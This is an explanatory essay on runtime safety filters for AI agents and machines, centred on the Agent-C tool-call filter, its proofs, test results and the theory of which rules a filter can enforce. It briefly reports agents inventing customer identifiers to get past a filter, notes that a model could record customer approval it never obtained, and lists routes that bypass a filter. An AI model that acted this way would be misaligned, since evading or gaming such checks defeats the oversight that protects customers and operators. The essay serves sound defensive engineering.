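# What the Guarantee of a Runtime Safety Filter Rests On

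## What a runtime safety filter is and what it promises

A runtime safety filter is a component between an AI model and whatever the model can act on. Each time the model proposes an action, the filter checks it against a rule, then allows, blocks or changes it before it takes effect. Engineers fit such filters to language models that call software tools and to neural networks that control vehicles and machines. The model itself is usually too large and irregular for anyone to prove much about it, but the filter is small enough to reason about. If every action has to pass through the filter, a proof about the filter covers what the whole system does.

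*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the filter as a function that takes the system's current state, $x$, and the proposed action, $u_{\rm des}$, and returns the action that runs, $u_{\rm act}$. Its first aim is to keep the system safe, and its second is to keep $u_{\rm act}$ as close to $u_{\rm des}$ as safety allows. A proposed action that passes the filter's check runs unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a fallback, which may be a refusal sent back to the model, a milder version of the same command, or the output of a separate and much simpler controller. The action changes the state, the model reads the new state, and the loop repeats.

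### A refund and a braking car

A shop might use a language model with access to tools as a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The shop's policy, the rule as its staff would state it, is that customers can return unused items within thirty days of delivery and never get back more than they paid. To issue a refund, the model writes a tool call containing a function name, an order number and an amount. The filter holds a specification, which is the formal version of the policy. Here the specification is a set of preconditions, which are conditions on the arguments and the current state that must be true before the call may run. The filter looks up the order, compares the dates, compares the amount with the price less any earlier refund, and refuses the call if either comparison fails.

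The shop's database doesn't record whether the customer has worn the coat, so the specification omits the policy's requirement that the coat be unused. An agent can therefore refund a worn coat with perfect conformance, meaning agreement with the specification, while breaking the policy.

Suppose a neural network drives a car, proposing a throttle, brake and steering command many times a second. An obstacle blocks the lane, and the car must stop before it. The filter works with the safe set, the states from which it can keep the car safe from then on. Checking only for contact would be worthless because the filter would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no command can save. At each step, the filter calculates whether full braking could still stop the car in time after one step of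 the proposed command. It lets the command through if so and otherwise brakes immediately.

### What a filter is not

A developer could instead train the model to respect the refund policy, or write the policy into the instructions the model reads before each conversation. Both make a forbidden refund less likely, but they can't stop one once the model has produced the call. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" requests, useful for guidance but unsuitable for enforcement wherever a hard mechanism is available. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 14 policy layers in production tools and found that 5 depend on the model's compliance, which an attacker can subvert by hiding a contrary instruction in text the model reads. None of the academic proposals in the same comparison depends on the model's compliance.

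A runtime monitor watches a running system and reports violations. If the violation is a payment, the report can help an auditor but doesn't stop the money from leaving the account. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, separates systems that report from systems that intervene, and notes that the source papers commonly call both "runtime monitoring". Whatever its developers call it, a monitor is part of a filter once its verdict decides whether an action goes ahead.

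A validator checks a complete plan or program before any of it runs. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) illustrates this with a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging blocks. Only 40 of its 100 first attempts were valid, but a robot behind a correct validator executes only valid plans, however often the model errs. The validator has the advantage of checking every step before the robot acts, but it needs the whole plan in advance. An agent that chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one can't provide that. A filter can work with such an agent, but it must decide about each action without knowing what the model will propose later.

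### Soundness and transparency

A good filter is both sound and transparent. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) gives the usual definitions of these properties. A filter is sound if every sequence of actions it outputs satisfies the specification. It is transparent if, whenever the unfiltered system would have satisfied the specification, the filter's output is equivalent to what the system would have done. Equivalence can be defined in different ways, the strictest of which requires the two to be identical.

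A filter that blocks everything is sound but not transparent. At the shop, it would stop every forbidden refund, but it would also deny a refund to the customer with a receipt and an unworn coat, and the shop would be better off without the agent. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) makes the same point about robots, which can avoid every failure if nobody turns them on. It also describes prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

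Blocking every command is not even sound for a car that is already moving, because the car keeps rolling towards the obstacle. Physical systems often have no neutral way to refuse a command, so a filter is only as sound as the fallback it switches to.

Transparency, as defined, protects only systems that comply from start to finish, so it still permits some bad filters. A filter could stop one forbidden refund, then refuse every later request, good or bad, and still satisfy the definition because the agent did misbehave once. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) closes this gap with "eventual transparency", which requires the filter to stop intervening once the system's remaining behaviour satisfies what remains of the rule.

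Hsu and colleagues show that an ideal filter exists in principle for a physical system. It passes every action that keeps the next state inside the largest possible safe set and overrides all others. Building it requires knowing that set, but for complicated systems engineers can generally compute only a smaller one. Real filters therefore tend to give up some transparency to stay sound, and the car brakes a little earlier than necessary.

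### The guarantee is a conditional

Written out, what a filter promises is this:

$$P_1 \land P_2 \land \dots \land P_n \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the system never violates the specification.}$$

According to Hsu and colleagues, a formal guarantee establishes the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failure. Critics sometimes object that such guarantees are meant to provide absolute safety, which is impossible, but Hsu and colleagues call this a misreading.

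- **P1.** The rule is one that a filter can enforce, given what it can see and do at the moment of decision.
- **P2.** The specification means what the people behind the policy meant.
- **P3.** The facts that the checks read, such as the delivery date or the distance to the obstacle, are true.
- **P4.** The filter's predictions about the consequences of an action are right, and the fallback does its job.
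- **P5.** Any solver that the filter consults answers correctly, and soon enough.
- **P6.** The code that runs matches the design in the proof, and no action takes a route around it.

The conclusion is about the specification, so it can hold even when P2 is false, as it does at the shop with the worn coat. Replacing "specification" with "policy" in the last line requires P2 as well. Some filters also need the premise that the situations they meet in use resemble their calibration data. Their conclusion is weaker because it only bounds the probability of a violation, so violations can happen even when every premise is true.

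The proof assumes nothing about the model. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds whatever the main controller is. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) likewise claims that its guarantees for language-model agents depend on the layer that enforces the rules, not on whether the model is correct or aligned. A developer can therefore retrain or replace the model without redoing the proof. But if any of the proof's premises is false, the proof gives no reason to expect the filter to stop a bad action, though it may still do so.

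Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything whose failure could make the guarantee false. For the refund filter, this includes the filter's code, the order database, the software that routes tool calls through the filter, and the machine the filter runs on, but not the language model. For the car, it includes the distance sensor and the brakes.

Solvers often belong to the trusted base too. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula about numbers, strings and other data, checks whether any values make it true, and returns "sat", "unsat" or "unknown". For example, it could check whether any refund larger than the purchase price satisfies all the refund preconditions, and "unsat" would mean that no such refund exists. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), runs an SMT solver at each step the agent takes. Simpler filters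 work without a solver. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small pieces of Python that inspect the arguments of a call and the state of the database.

An optimisation solver searches for the best value that meets a set of constraints. In the car, it can find the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed, often using a constraint from a control barrier function. The car then slows gently, whereas a filter that could only switch to full braking would throw the passengers against their seat belts.

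### From fighter jets to tool calls

The idea comes from both software security and aviation. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analysed program monitors that could terminate a program, suppress one of its actions while letting it keep running, or insert actions of their own. Aviation engineers call the arrangement run time assurance, and its best-known success came on 5 May 2016.

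A student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over, rolled the wings level, and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* explains that the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile generated from onboard elevation data, and acts at the instant the two touch. This check doesn't require any information about the main controller, which in this case was an unconscious person. The US Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, later credited the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. The latest confirmed case in that count was from July 2020.

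Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers ranked preventing collisions last among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Pilots could switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so, which would have left them with no protection. So in 1995 researchers had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they could wait no longer. From the results, the team decided that a recovery is not a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, which gave them a practical engineering target for transparency. The system is also required to stand down when a subsystem that supports it has failed, which in effect withdraws the guarantee when one of its premises no longer holds.

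Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error, adopted the same mechanism under the name "shield", often using it during training. From 2025 on, others applied the check to the tool calls of language-model agents, and commercial products followed. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites Microsoft Defender for AI Agents, which has evaluated the intent and destination of every agent action since January 2026.

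### How today's agent filters compare

The filters that now go by similar names decide in quite different ways. The table draws on the survey by Dantas and colleagues.

| System | What decides | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Rules with a trigger and a condition | Prevents over 90% of unsafe executions by code agents |
| Agent-C | An SMT solver, on rules about the order of actions | 100% conformance |
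| ProbGuard | A probability model fitted to earlier runs | 65% less unsafe behaviour in household agents |
| LlamaFirewall | Learned detectors plus analysis of generated code | Attack success down 90%, to 1.75% |
| VeriGuard | A policy that a prover has verified beforehand | No figure in the survey |

The figures in the right-hand column don't rank the systems, because the systems faced different tasks and the figures measure different things. Only the systems in the first two rows and the last row give a definite verdict on whether a written rule is met. ProbGuard estimates how likely a violation is, and LlamaFirewall's learned parts come with no formal guarantee. Dantas and colleagues note that the guarantees of runtime systems cover single steps or short horizons. They also looked up the runtime overhead of six systems and found that only AgentSpec's developers had reported it in milliseconds.

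Results differ on whether an agent remains useful under a filter. One study in the survey tested two open-weight models on a benchmark of customer-service transactions. The filter intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. When blocked, agents made up customer identifiers to get around the filter. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen models on a related benchmark. Unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, while guarded agents executed none. The guard did not significantly change task success when each refusal included the violated rule and a hint. *Reason Less, Verify More* reports that checks can raise task success by stopping wrong database entries from which the agent could not have recovered. What the agent receives after a refusal may account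 for much of the difference between these results, though none of the experiments isolates its effect.

The evidence for the claim of 100% conformance is thin. Dantas and colleagues grade the claim "Very Low", the lowest of four grades, because it rests on two studies in narrow domains. Seven of the nine main claims in their survey get the same grade. Outside researchers also can't always check a filter's results. *MENTOR* (2026), which presents a competing filter, had to leave Agent-C out of its experiments because Agent-C's code was not yet public.

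## One guarantee taken apart: a filter on an agent's tool calls

Agent-C is a convenient filter to examine because its developers, a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, published the whole argument in December 2025, including the rule language, algorithms and proofs. It enforces rules about the sequence of tool calls, such as "authenticate the customer before reading an order". A filter that looked at each call in isolation couldn't enforce that rule, because whether the agent may read an order depends on whether it has already authenticated the customer.

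### From a rule to a formula

For each tool call in a session, Agent-C records the tool's name, arguments and output, along with some facts about the database just before the call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* defines five predicates for writing rules about this record. `Before` requires an earlier call to another tool, and `After` requires a later one. `Forall` restricts the arguments of every call to a tool, `Exists` requires at least one such call, and `Seq` requires two calls in a given order. Rules can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". They can also refer to the outputs of earlier calls and to database facts that Agent-C looks up through read functions, which the tools' developers write.

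In the retail tests, the agent may read an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the customer it found owns the order. Agent-C translates this into first-order logic. Let $T_t$ be the tool at position $t$ in the record, $y_t$ its output, and $\mathrm{owner}_t$ the owner of the requested order according to the database at that moment. Leaving out a further check that the order exists, the rule becomes

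$$\forall t\,\big(T_t=\text{read order}\;\Rightarrow\;\exists t'<t:\; T_{t'}=\text{find user}\,\land\, y_{t'}\neq\text{error}\,\land\,\mathrm{owner}_t=y_{t'}\big).$$

The record also becomes a formula that specifies what happened at each position so far and leaves later positions open. Two extra axioms make every session finite by requiring that an end marker appear at some position and that no tool call follow it.

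### The check before each call

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C checks that the arguments have the right types and runs the read functions that the tool's rules need. It then appends the call to the record, joins the record's formula to the specification, and passes the result to Z3, a widely used SMT solver. The call runs if Z3 returns "sat" within two minutes. Otherwise, Agent-C discards it.

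In one retail test, a simulated customer named Aarav Anderson wants to exchange two tea kettles. The agent, running on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, first tries to read his order. The rule requires an earlier lookup, but this call is at position 0, so no values make the formula true and Agent-C discards the call. The model then looks Anderson up by name and postcode, which the policy accepts as an alternative to email, and completes the exchange. With DynaGuard, a filter in which a second language model judges each call, the same agent read the order without authenticating him and passed on the details.

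Agent-C's next step after refusing a call depends on how much access the developers have to the model. With open-weight models, Agent-C can rewind the text to the start of the call and have the model generate a different one. Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities that this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again. After a set number of failures, it writes into the record a dummy call named `emit_error`, whose only effect is to give the model information about what went wrong.

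A session ends when the model answers in plain text instead of calling a tool. Agent-C then appends the end marker and runs the check one last time. If Z3 returns "sat", the session ends in the state End_safe. Otherwise, it ends in End_error.

### What counts as compliant

A filter would block every call if it required the record so far to guarantee that the agent will obey the rules. No unfinished record can guarantee that, because an agent that has behaved perfectly could still read a stranger's order on its next call.

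Agent-C therefore rejects a record only when every possible continuation breaks the specification. With $\tau$ for the record's formula and $\Psi$ for the specification's, the definition is

$$\tau \text{ is compliant with } \Psi \;\iff\; (\tau \Rightarrow \neg\Psi)\ \text{is not valid}.$$

A formula is valid if it is true whatever values its variables take. Under the definition, a record is therefore compliant exactly when $\tau \land \Psi$ is satisfiable, which Z3 checks. This means there is at least one way to continue the record to an end that satisfies every rule.

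This definition is right for prohibitions. An agent that hasn't yet done anything forbidden can always comply by stopping, so "compliant" means "no violation so far".

The definition does make the formula harder for Z3 to solve. *VIGIL* (2026), a filter for the packaged skills that some agents load, checks its rules against a finite recorded history, so "for every position" can be expanded into a list of cases. Agent-C's formula also covers calls that haven't happened yet, so its quantifiers have to stay, and solvers sometimes fail to reach an answer on quantified formulas about strings and numbers.

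### The two theorems

Theorem 2, which the developers call soundness, covers a single call. If the record $\tau$ is compliant and Agent-C lets the call $c$ through, then the record with $c$ appended is compliant too:

$$\big(\tau \vdash \Psi\ \text{ and Agent-C returns } c\big)\;\Rightarrow\;\tau\cdot c \vdash \Psi.$$

The proof has two cases because only two lines of the algorithm can return a call. The first does so only after Z3 has returned "sat" for the record with that call in it, which is the definition of compliance. The second returns `emit_error`, which no rule mentions. Adding this dummy entry to the record can't break any other rule, because the language cannot refer to the immediately next call.

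Theorem 3 covers whole sessions. Every run that starts from an empty record and ends in End_safe is compliant at every point. The proof models the agent as a machine with six kinds of step: getting output from the model, issuing a call, executing it, returning the result to the model, ending safely and ending in error. The proof then uses induction to show that every step except the error ending keeps a compliant record compliant.

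One part of that argument is wrong, because a tool's output can end compliance. Agent-C adds the output to the record when the tool returns. According to the proof, this step is safe because rules refer only to the outputs of past calls, but the output belongs to a past call as soon as the model proposes another one. Suppose an agent must close any file it opens, closing a file requires an earlier login that returned "ok", and the agent may log in only once. The agent opens a file and then logs in. Both calls pass because Z3 can treat the login's unknown output as "ok". The login then returns "denied", and no continuation complies.

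Theorem 3 still holds because of the final check. A session reaches End_safe only if Z3 returns "sat" for the complete record, and a complete record that satisfies the rules is a compliant continuation of every earlier stage. Theorem 3 therefore hardly depends on the earlier checks, and would also hold for a system that let every call run and checked only once, before ending the session. For a shop that wants to stop forbidden refunds, Theorem 2 is the useful result because it applies before the money is sent. The mistake doesn't affect that protection, since Z3 must return "sat" for each real call before it runs.

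### What the proof takes for granted

Both proofs are short because much of what matters happens outside them. They rely on at least seven premises.

1. Z3's "sat" answers are correct. The developers describe their decision procedure as sound and take this from the solver. A wrong "unsat" or a timeout only costs the customer some service, but a wrong "sat" can let a violation through.
2. The read functions return the truth. The proof treats whatever they return as the state of the database. If the function that compares a refund's destination with the original payment method has a bug, Agent-C can approve the wrong refund without contradicting any theorem.
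3. Nothing else changes the database. The developers state this assumption openly. Agent-C reads the facts, waits for Z3 and only then runs the call, so a shop whose website and warehouse write to the same database breaks the assumption all day long.
4. The formula matches the policy. The developers define the meaning of their rule language by its translation into logic, so the translation is correct by definition, but the program that performs it may not be. People also have to turn the English policy into rules before the proof begins. The printed refund rule, for instance, accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its identifier, whereas the policy requires an existing card.
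5. Only checked calls have effects. In the formal model, a single kind of step changes the database, and it executes only calls that Agent-C has let through. An agent that could also reach the database through a command line would be outside the model.
6. Entries in the record mean what the rules take them to mean. The policy requires the customer's explicit "yes" before any change to an order. To make that checkable, the developers added a tool named `action_confirmed`, which the model calls to record the customer's approval and which does nothing else. A model that calls it without asking the customer satisfies the formula, so for this rule the protection depends on the model after all.
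7. A session is one uninterrupted run. In the formal model, the run ends at the first plain-text reply, and Theorem 3 starts from an empty record. A customer-service conversation contains many replies. The record has to carry over between them, or the agent would need to authenticate the customer again each time, but the formal model doesn't include this.

A contradictory specification at least fails safely. If no session can satisfy the rules, Z3 can't correctly return "sat" for any call, so the agent can do nothing.

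### Duties that may never be met

The developers illustrate `After` with a rule that an agent which opens a file must later close it. When the agent proposes to open the file, Z3 returns "sat" because the agent could still close it later, so the file opens. If the model then replies in plain text, the session ends in End_error with the file still open. Agent-C doesn't close the file itself, and Theorem 3 doesn't apply because it covers only sessions that end in End_safe. It also doesn't cover a session that crashes halfway, or one in which the model keeps proposing bad calls until somebody switches it off.

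A compliant record may therefore not satisfy the specification yet. The developers blur this distinction when they introduce the notation $\tau \vdash \Psi$, because they also explain it as membership in the set of records that the specification accepts. The two descriptions agree for a finished record but differ while a file is open.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) draws the distinction more carefully. In its system, ContrAgent, an unfinished record can satisfy or violate a rule either permanently or temporarily. An open file is a temporary violation. ContrAgent blocks only permanent violations, so it too lets the agent open the file, but it counts the rule as violated if the session ends with the file still open.

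Agent-C checks that a good future exists but cannot bring it about, whereas the filter on the braking car could apply the brakes itself. The good future may also depend on other people's systems. The formula leaves the outputs of future calls open, so Z3 can assume any outputs that satisfy the rules, as it did with the login.

Later filters narrow the gap, though the model still has to make the required call itself. *MENTOR* treats the session as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment chooses their outcomes. It blocks the call that ends the session while a duty is open, and its refusals include advice about what to do next. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a plan before it calls any tool. A verifier then checks that the required follow-up actions occur on every path through the plan that ends in success. One of the test rules requires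 an agent to read a file back after writing it. The paper points out that a filter that judges calls one at a time can block a write that lacks an earlier read but can't ensure that the later read happens.

The tests of Agent-C probably provide little evidence about duties. The developers also had a language model write rules for the retail agent, and their prompt explained only `before` and forbidden sequences. If the retail rules they wrote themselves were of the same kind, an agent could always comply by stopping, and the problem of the open file would never have come up.

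### The tests on retail and airline tasks

The developers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They used its 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks and wrote 17 adversarial cases for each setting. In those cases, the customer pushes for something the policy forbids, such as cancelling someone else's reservation or sending a refund to a different account.

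They counted a task towards conformance if the agent followed the specified rules throughout, and towards utility if it also completed the task. The table gives percentages for the ordinary tasks, with retail before the slash and airline after it. Agent-C's conformance was 100% in every row.

| Model | Conformance, no filter | Utility, no filter | Utility, AgentSpec | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
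| Qwen3-8B | 23.5 / 34.7 | 11.3 / 12.0 | 29.4 / 26.7 | 42.1 / 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4 / 30.7 | 17.5 / 14.7 | 32.0 / 34.0 | 52.8 / 35.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7 / 35.3 | 25.5 / 17.3 | 37.4 / 38.7 | 53.3 / 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 / 70.0 | 76.5 / 42.0 | not tested | 80.5 / 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.9 / 71.3 | 71.0 / 38.0 | not tested | 73.6 / 42.8 |

Agent-C helped the small models most. Part of that gain comes from the definition of utility, since an unfiltered agent scores nothing for a task if it breaks a rule while completing it. For the two commercial models, the gains were between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points. AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules without a solver, beat Agent-C once, on airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. AgentSpec's conformance on the ordinary tasks ranged from 65% to 86%. DynaGuard's ranged from 66% to 80%, and its utility never reached 25%.

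In the 17 adversarial retail cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a filter followed the rules in only 4 and carried out the harmful request in 5. With Agent-C, no model carried out a harmful request. These models date from 2025, but newer ones still break rules without a filter. He et al. found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, followed the rules in 82% of airline tasks and 88% of retail tasks on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench.

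The abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 77.4% and 83.7% figures are averages over all 199 tasks, including the adversarial cases, which pull them down. The first version of the abstract also gave utility figures that don't match the paper's tables. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, corrects them to a rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

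Another experiment separates the benefit of the check from the benefit of a good recovery. The developers ran Qwen3-8B with the cruder method, in which Agent-C prompts the model again instead of rewinding its text. Conformance stayed at 100%, but retail utility fell from 42.1% to 36.5%. The filter also slows the agent. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on an ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 without it.

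### What "100% conformance" was measured against

To score conformance, the developers analysed the record of each finished session. They don't describe a separate checker or any human grading against the English policy. If the analysis used the same formulas as the filter, a score below 100% would have exposed a bug in the program, so the result is some evidence that the program works. It isn't evidence that the formulas are right, because a filter with an empty specification would also score 100% against its own rules.

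The harm score depends on the policy too, even though the developers listed the malicious calls for each adversarial case by hand. Their table of metrics counts a case as harmful only if the agent also broke the policy, so 100% conformance guarantees zero harm.

Utility does include an outside check. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* explains that the benchmark compares the environment at the end of the conversation with an annotated target state. The annotations also had errors, and the maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026.

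Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested a similar filter that allows a call when Z3 returns "sat". They counted a call that changes the database as invalid if the benchmark did not expect it. About half of those calls were invalid without the filter, and 29% were invalid with it. Some of the remaining invalid calls may have broken no rule, since an agent can book the wrong flight without violating the policy. Their filter also relied on a language model to extract the facts from the conversation, a weakness that Agent-C mostly avoids by using read functions.

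Their work also shows a weakness in treating "sat" as approval, because the filter then allows anything the formulas don't rule out. One early draft of their specification allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but didn't forbid later ones, so Z3 could satisfy the formula for a late cancellation, and the filter let it through. Scored against that draft, the late cancellation would have counted as conformant.

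These filters have no common benchmark by which to compare them. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that AgentSpec and three other enforcement systems each came with its own benchmark. He et al. report 100% conformance for Soteria on 207 tasks with four models, again measured against formulas they had prepared themselves. While auditing the results, they found that some formulas misstated the policy and others were missing, and they corrected the set.

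## Which policies a filter can enforce

Agent-C can let an agent open a file, but it can't make the agent close it. A rule that every opened file must be closed is beyond any filter that has to decide on each action before it knows the next one, and so are some other rules. Whether premise P1 holds for a given rule is a mathematical question, and much of the answer was worked out before language models existed.

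### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows in a finite stretch of behaviour. "Never refund more than the customer paid" is one, because the record up to the excessive refund proves the violation and nothing the agent does later can repair it. Let $P$ be the set of action sequences that obey the rule, and let $\sigma_{\le n}$ be the first $n$ actions of a sequence $\sigma$, which may be infinite. Then $P$ is a safety property if

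$$\sigma\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists n\;\forall\tau:\;\sigma_{\le n}\,\tau\notin P,$$

where $\tau$ ranges over all possible continuations. A finite sequence that no continuation can repair is a bad prefix. All other finite sequences are good prefixes.

A liveness property, such as "a confirmation eventually follows every payment", requires something to happen eventually. However long the agent has gone without confirming, it could still confirm on its next call, so this rule has no bad prefixes. Formally, every finite sequence has some continuation in $P$.

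Many rules mix safety and liveness. Ligatti and colleagues cite a 1987 proof that every rule about individual sequences combines one safety property and one liveness property. In "Never refund too much, and always send a receipt", the first clause is the safety property and the second is the liveness property.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that follow a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. He argued that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

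Such a monitor observes a single run, so it can only enforce rules that each run obeys or breaks by itself. This excludes limits on information flow. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, which a single run doesn't show. Similarly, no filter could check from a single conversation that an agent's refund decisions don't depend on the customer's nationality.

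The monitor also has no information about what the program will do next. It can't allow an unacceptable sequence on the chance that a later step will correct it, because the program might halt first. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

In Schneider's example, a seller whose customer has paid may do nothing except serve that customer. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the seller can still take the money and stop work. The stronger rule, that a customer who pays will be served, is not a safety property.

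Some safety properties are also unenforceable, such as "Nobody waits more than 30 seconds for a resource", because time keeps passing after the program is stopped. If the limit is 30 program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it, because stopping the program also stops the count. A developer could similarly require a payment to be confirmed within ten calls. After nine calls without a confirmation, the filter would block everything except a confirmation. The agent could then never break the rule, but if it stopped at that point, the payment would stay unconfirmed.

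Developers can also replace an unenforceable rule with a stricter one that is a safety property. For example, to stop a program from leaking file contents, a monitor can forbid it to send any messages after it reads a file. This sacrifices transparency because the monitor also blocks harmless messages.

### Holding actions back

Monitors can enforce more policies if they can edit a program's actions as well as stop the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves this for edit automata, abstract machines that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can hold back an action that might violate the policy, let the program continue as if the action had run, and release the action once the whole sequence obeys the policy, similar to how databases handle transactions.

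This is enough to enforce the rule about payments and confirmations. The automaton holds each payment until a confirmation arrives, then releases both. If no confirmation arrives, it never releases the payment. The output always obeys the rule, and all of a compliant program's actions are carried out in their original order.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite sequence satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings satisfy it, and the automaton can release the actions it has held at each of those beginnings. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

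The automaton can't enforce the policy "Every file that the program opens must eventually be closed." A program could open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. It closes every file, but after the first step at least one file is always open, so the automaton never reaches a point where it can safely release anything. The payment rule avoids this problem only if one confirmation can settle all outstanding payments. If each confirmation applies to only one payment, payments can overlap as the files do, and an automaton that has to preserve the order of actions can't enforce the rule.

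Inserting actions helps when repeating them does no harm. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a San Francisco cable car, where passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding. A monitor can insert the action of showing a ticket as the passenger boards, because showing it again later is merely redundant. A payment filter could likewise send a confirmation itself, if duplicates are harmless and the filter has any passwords it needs.

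Holding an action back, however, only works if the monitor can simulate the action's result for the program in the meantime. It can't do this for an email when the program needs the reply, because the reply won't come until the email is sent. Ligatti and colleagues had already shown in 2003 that if the monitor must pass on each valid action before the program produces the next, edit automata can enforce only safety properties, unless something already restricts which sequences the program can produce. Language-model agents usually need each action to return a value before they can continue, and Ligatti and colleagues considered this stricter requirement appropriate for interactive programs of that kind.

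### Tool calls that nobody can undo

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a similar limit for filters on the tool calls of language-model agents. The filter may allow a call, block it or substitute another, but it can't undo a call that has run. It must be sound, and transparent in the strictest sense. It decides using a finite set of internal states, a fixed number of stored values, and counters. It can also consult a fixed list of yes-or-no facts supplied from outside, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list.

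Let $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ be the set of good prefixes, $\mathcal T$ the tests that the filter can apply to the data in a call, and $\Pi$ the list of facts. $\mathsf{RA}[\mathcal T;\Pi]$ stands for everything that a machine of this kind can recognise. Theorem 1 states that, for any rule that at least one sequence obeys,

$$P\text{ is enforceable}\iff P\text{ is a safety property}\;\land\;\mathrm{Good}(P)\in\mathsf{RA}[\mathcal T;\Pi].$$

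One direction of the proof constructs the filter. The filter runs alongside the agent, uses the machine that recognises good prefixes to check each call, and blocks any call that would produce a bad prefix. It is sound because every sequence that breaks a safety property has a bad prefix, and transparent because no compliant sequence has one.

Conversely, suppose that a filter enforces $P$ but $P$ is not a safety property. Then some sequence $x$ breaks $P$ even though each of its finite beginnings has a compliant continuation. Suppose the agent proposes the calls in $x$ one at a time. At each call, the filter has the same information it would have at that point in a compliant sequence, so transparency requires it to allow the call. It therefore allows all of $x$ and isn't sound. The filter also provides the required machine, which runs the filter on any finite sequence and rejects the sequence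 at the first call the filter alters.

For example, under the payment rule, the filter has to allow a proposed payment because the agent may be about to confirm it, which would make the sequence compliant. If the agent never confirms it, the money has gone and the filter can do nothing about it. Ray shows that neither random decisions nor substitute calls get around this limit. Agent-C rejects a record only when every continuation breaks the rules. This is essentially the test that the theorem prescribes, so Agent-C's trouble with the open file comes from the rule rather than the test.

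Developers can often avoid this problem by rewriting the rule so that the required step comes before the action. A requirement to obtain confirmation before paying is a safety property, and the retail policy in Agent-C's tests has this form because it requires the customer's "yes" before any change to an order. Developers can also have the model submit a plan in advance, as Soteria does, so that the check covers later calls too.

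Theorem 1 assumes that the yes-or-no facts are correct, which is reasonable when the filter looks up a name in a list of approved recipients. But one of Ray's example policies forbids an assistant to email personal information to anyone not on the list, and deciding whether a text contains personal information requires a judge that can make mistakes. A filter that relies on such a judge enforces the policy as the judge interprets it, and Ray handles the errors separately, with statistics. The theorem also assumes that a blocked call has no outside effect. That is reasonable for a refund, but not for a command to a moving car, which keeps moving when the command is blocked.

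### Rules that count

Suppose a payments assistant may send no recipient more than $500 in a day. The filter keeps a running total for each combination of recipient and date, and blocks any payment that would take that total above $500. A new date starts a new total, so the filter never has to reset a total, but it needs a trustworthy clock.

Before deploying the filter, its developers might want to check whether the rule could block anything. If no sequence of calls could trigger it, whoever wrote it probably made a mistake. Ray proves that a program can always determine this for caps of this kind, even with no limit on the number of recipients or payments.

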